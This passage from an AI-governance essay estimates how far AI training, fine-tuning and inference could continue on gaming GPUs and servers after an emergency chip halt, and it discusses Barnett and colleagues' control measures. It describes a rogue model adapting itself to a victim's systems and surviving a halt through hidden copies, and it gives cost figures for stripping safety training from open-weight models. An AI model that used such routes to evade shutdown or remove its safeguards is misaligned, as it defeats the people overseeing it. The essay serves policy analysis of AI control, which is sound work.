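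After a halt, volunteers training the example model on gaming GPUs would need about 11,000 cards running continuously for a year, assuming 50 trillion operations per second per card and the sixfold loss. Between 3 and 8 million gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory exist, so a popular public project could conceivably find enough. However, nobody has yet trained a model of that size this way, and each copy of the model would need almost 700 cards just for its memory. Repeating Grok 4's training would take about 1.9 million cards for a year, which is hard to imagine even with enthusiastic public support.

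Ordinary servers are a more serious possibility. At the best measured rate for Intel's AMX units, 21.3 trillion operations per second, 25,000 CPUs could train the example model in about two months. Large cloud companies have far more servers than that, already connected by fast networks. Training would actually take longer, because that rate comes from an inference test of one part of a model, and training runs also lose time to communication between servers. Grok 4's training would take the same 25,000 CPUs about 30 years. A government that wanted to break a halt could use a million servers and, in theory, finish that training in nine months. Other governments would probably notice, but only if they were watching ordinary servers as well as accelerators.

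### Fine-tuning after a halt

Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further to teach it a task or change how it behaves. It takes the same 6 operations per parameter per token as the original training, but uses far fewer tokens. Ten million tokens, about as much text as 75 long novels, is a generous amount for changing a model's style or removing its refusals. Fine-tuning a dense model with 27 billion parameters on that many tokens takes 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, or about 9 hours on one gaming GPU.

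Updating all 27 billion parameters would take 432 GB of memory, at 16 bytes each. QLoRA, a method from 2023, needs much less because it keeps the original weights fixed in 4-bit form and trains only a small set of additional parameters, called an adapter. The model and its adapter then fit on a 24 GB card.

The same approach could work for the example model on a server with 768 GB of memory. Training on ten million tokens would take about 11 days on a CPU at 2 trillion operations per second, or about 25 hours at the best AMX rate. A rogue model could therefore adapt itself to a particular victim's systems after a full halt, and people could remove the safety training from open-weight models. Developers might eventually release models that resist fine-tuning, but Barnett and colleagues give that idea their lowest rating for technological readiness.

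Larger changes are harder. Training the smaller version of a rogue model described earlier, which has 27 billion parameters, on 5 billion tokens of text would take 8 × 10²⁰ operations. Thirty-two gaming GPUs could do that in about 6 days if their connections were fast enough. But the large model would first have to write the 5 billion tokens, which would take one CPU server 16 years or a hundred servers about two months. A model that already had the text when the accelerators stopped would be much closer to finishing.

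### Algorithmic progress

All these figures assume today's methods, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. By common estimates, the computation needed to train a model to a given level has fallen each year to about a third of the previous year's level. If that continued, a gaming GPU that would now take 1,800 years to match the example model could do it in one year about seven years from now. Matching Grok 4 in one year on the same GPU would take between eleven and twelve years of progress.

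The cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year depending on the level, according to Epoch AI. Part of the drop comes from cheaper chips, but much of it comes from better and smaller models. Algorithmic progress therefore weakens both effects of a halt, because it lets people train on less hardware and lets a model with a given ability run on smaller machines.

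The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks some undiscovered design could learn far more efficiently than current models. He points to the human brain, which runs on about 20 watts, far less than a gaming GPU, and learns from much less text than a language model does. With such a design, an ordinary gaming GPU might be enough to train a system more capable than today's best. If he is right, a halt that leaves gaming GPUs alone would fail as soon as somebody found the design, regardless of the number of accelerators or the distance between them.

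The brain shows that such efficiency is physically possible. But it is little help in predicting when anyone will achieve it in software, or whether such software would run well on a GPU, which works very differently from a brain. An adult brain is also the product of a long evolution, and it is unclear how much of that process a designer would have to repeat.

A halt would slow the search for more efficient designs but not end it, because most research computing goes into experiments. Researchers could still work on theory and test small models on gaming GPUs, and a sufficiently efficient design would by definition not need a large test. Barnett and colleagues therefore also consider restricting research by banning particular lines of work, monitoring researchers' computers, and tracking key researchers' locations and employers. These measures would intrude on people far more than datacenter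 inspections do. Because ideas are easier to hide than clusters of accelerators, the restrictions would also be hard to enforce.

### Restricting training, inference and post-training

Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, restricting inference and restricting post-training as three separate capacities because these activities need such different hardware. Post-training covers whatever developers do to a model after the main training phase, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They write that if dangerous models already exist, governments would need to concentrate on inference, and measures that apply only to training would matter less.

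Some of the measures they list would restrict training more than the use of existing models. Authorities could limit the speed of the connections between chips, which would hamper large training runs while letting many smaller groups of chips serve users. Manufacturers could build accelerators that run models but cannot train them efficiently, which Barnett and colleagues think would take significant effort but not a breakthrough. Either measure would make a long halt less disruptive, because hospitals and businesses could keep using the models they have. But neither would stop a rogue model that was already trained.

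A moratorium on chip production would close or inspect the few dozen factories that make advanced chips. Rival states could verify it easily, and Barnett and colleagues think it might delay dangerous AI by decades if it started early enough, even without controls on existing chips. But every accelerator already in use would keep running, so the moratorium would only guard against future models.

The other plan, Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that governments act only after AI has become very advanced and caused substantial harm. It begins with an emergency shutdown and continues with worldwide monitoring of computing. It would rely mainly on strict limits on training, but might also have to restrict the post-training and inference of existing models. Barnett and colleagues hope the plan could exempt consumer computers, but they say it could not if sufficiently advanced models had already spread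 or if dangerous activities had come to need very little computing.

The first condition may be close to being met for hacking, since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier. In that case, the authorities would have to limit sales of gaming GPUs and personal computers or require monitoring on some of them. Barnett and colleagues rate this among the least developed of their measures but see no technical obstacle to monitoring datacenters.

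*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an earlier research agenda, distinguishes the ability to stop dangerous AI work from the decision to stop it. Its "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop this work on demand. Its "Halt" is a worldwide moratorium on developing and deploying frontier AI, which might last for decades. The Halt is much longer and broader than an emergency chip halt, and its main purpose is to keep anyone from building a system smarter than humans. One question the agenda leaves open is which computers governments would have to monitor once the moratorium began. That depends largely on which models people had already downloaded by then, which is one reason the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants governments to act early.

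### What a full halt does to each activity

The table combines these calculations with the earlier ones about running models. Its hardware figure for mass deployment is derived from Epoch AI's estimate for agents with long histories.

| Activity | Hardware it needs today | Effect of a full halt |
|---|---|---|
| Training a frontier model on the scale of Grok 4 | About 160,000 accelerators for three months | Stops. Only a state with about a million servers to spare could attempt it |
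| Training the example model | About 2,700 accelerators for a month | Stops at first. Tens of thousands of CPUs or gaming GPUs could in theory replace the accelerators |
| Running a million copies of the example model | About 240,000 Blackwell chips | Nearly all copies stop |
| Reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model | Many machines that write attempts, and a few that update the weights | Slows down, but can continue on gaming GPUs |
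| Fine-tuning with 10 million tokens | One gaming GPU or one large server | Continues, taking hours or days |
| Running one copy of the example model | One server with 768 GB of memory | Continues at about a tenth of the speed |

A halt is better at preventing new training than at containing existing models when the feared model is larger than any that exists, and when nobody can reach the same ability by fine-tuning an existing model or letting it reason for longer. The halt also has to last, because a developer loses only the time that the chips are off, whereas a rogue model may lose its chance to act if defenders find its copies during the halt.

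A halt contains a rogue model about as well as it prevents new training if the model has never left its developer's accelerators, or if it is dangerous only when very many copies are running. If a dangerous model's weights are already public, preventing the next model doesn't remove the danger from this one. Barnett and colleagues warn that regulating dangerous AI after its release "will require much more invasive measures, and may not be possible at all".
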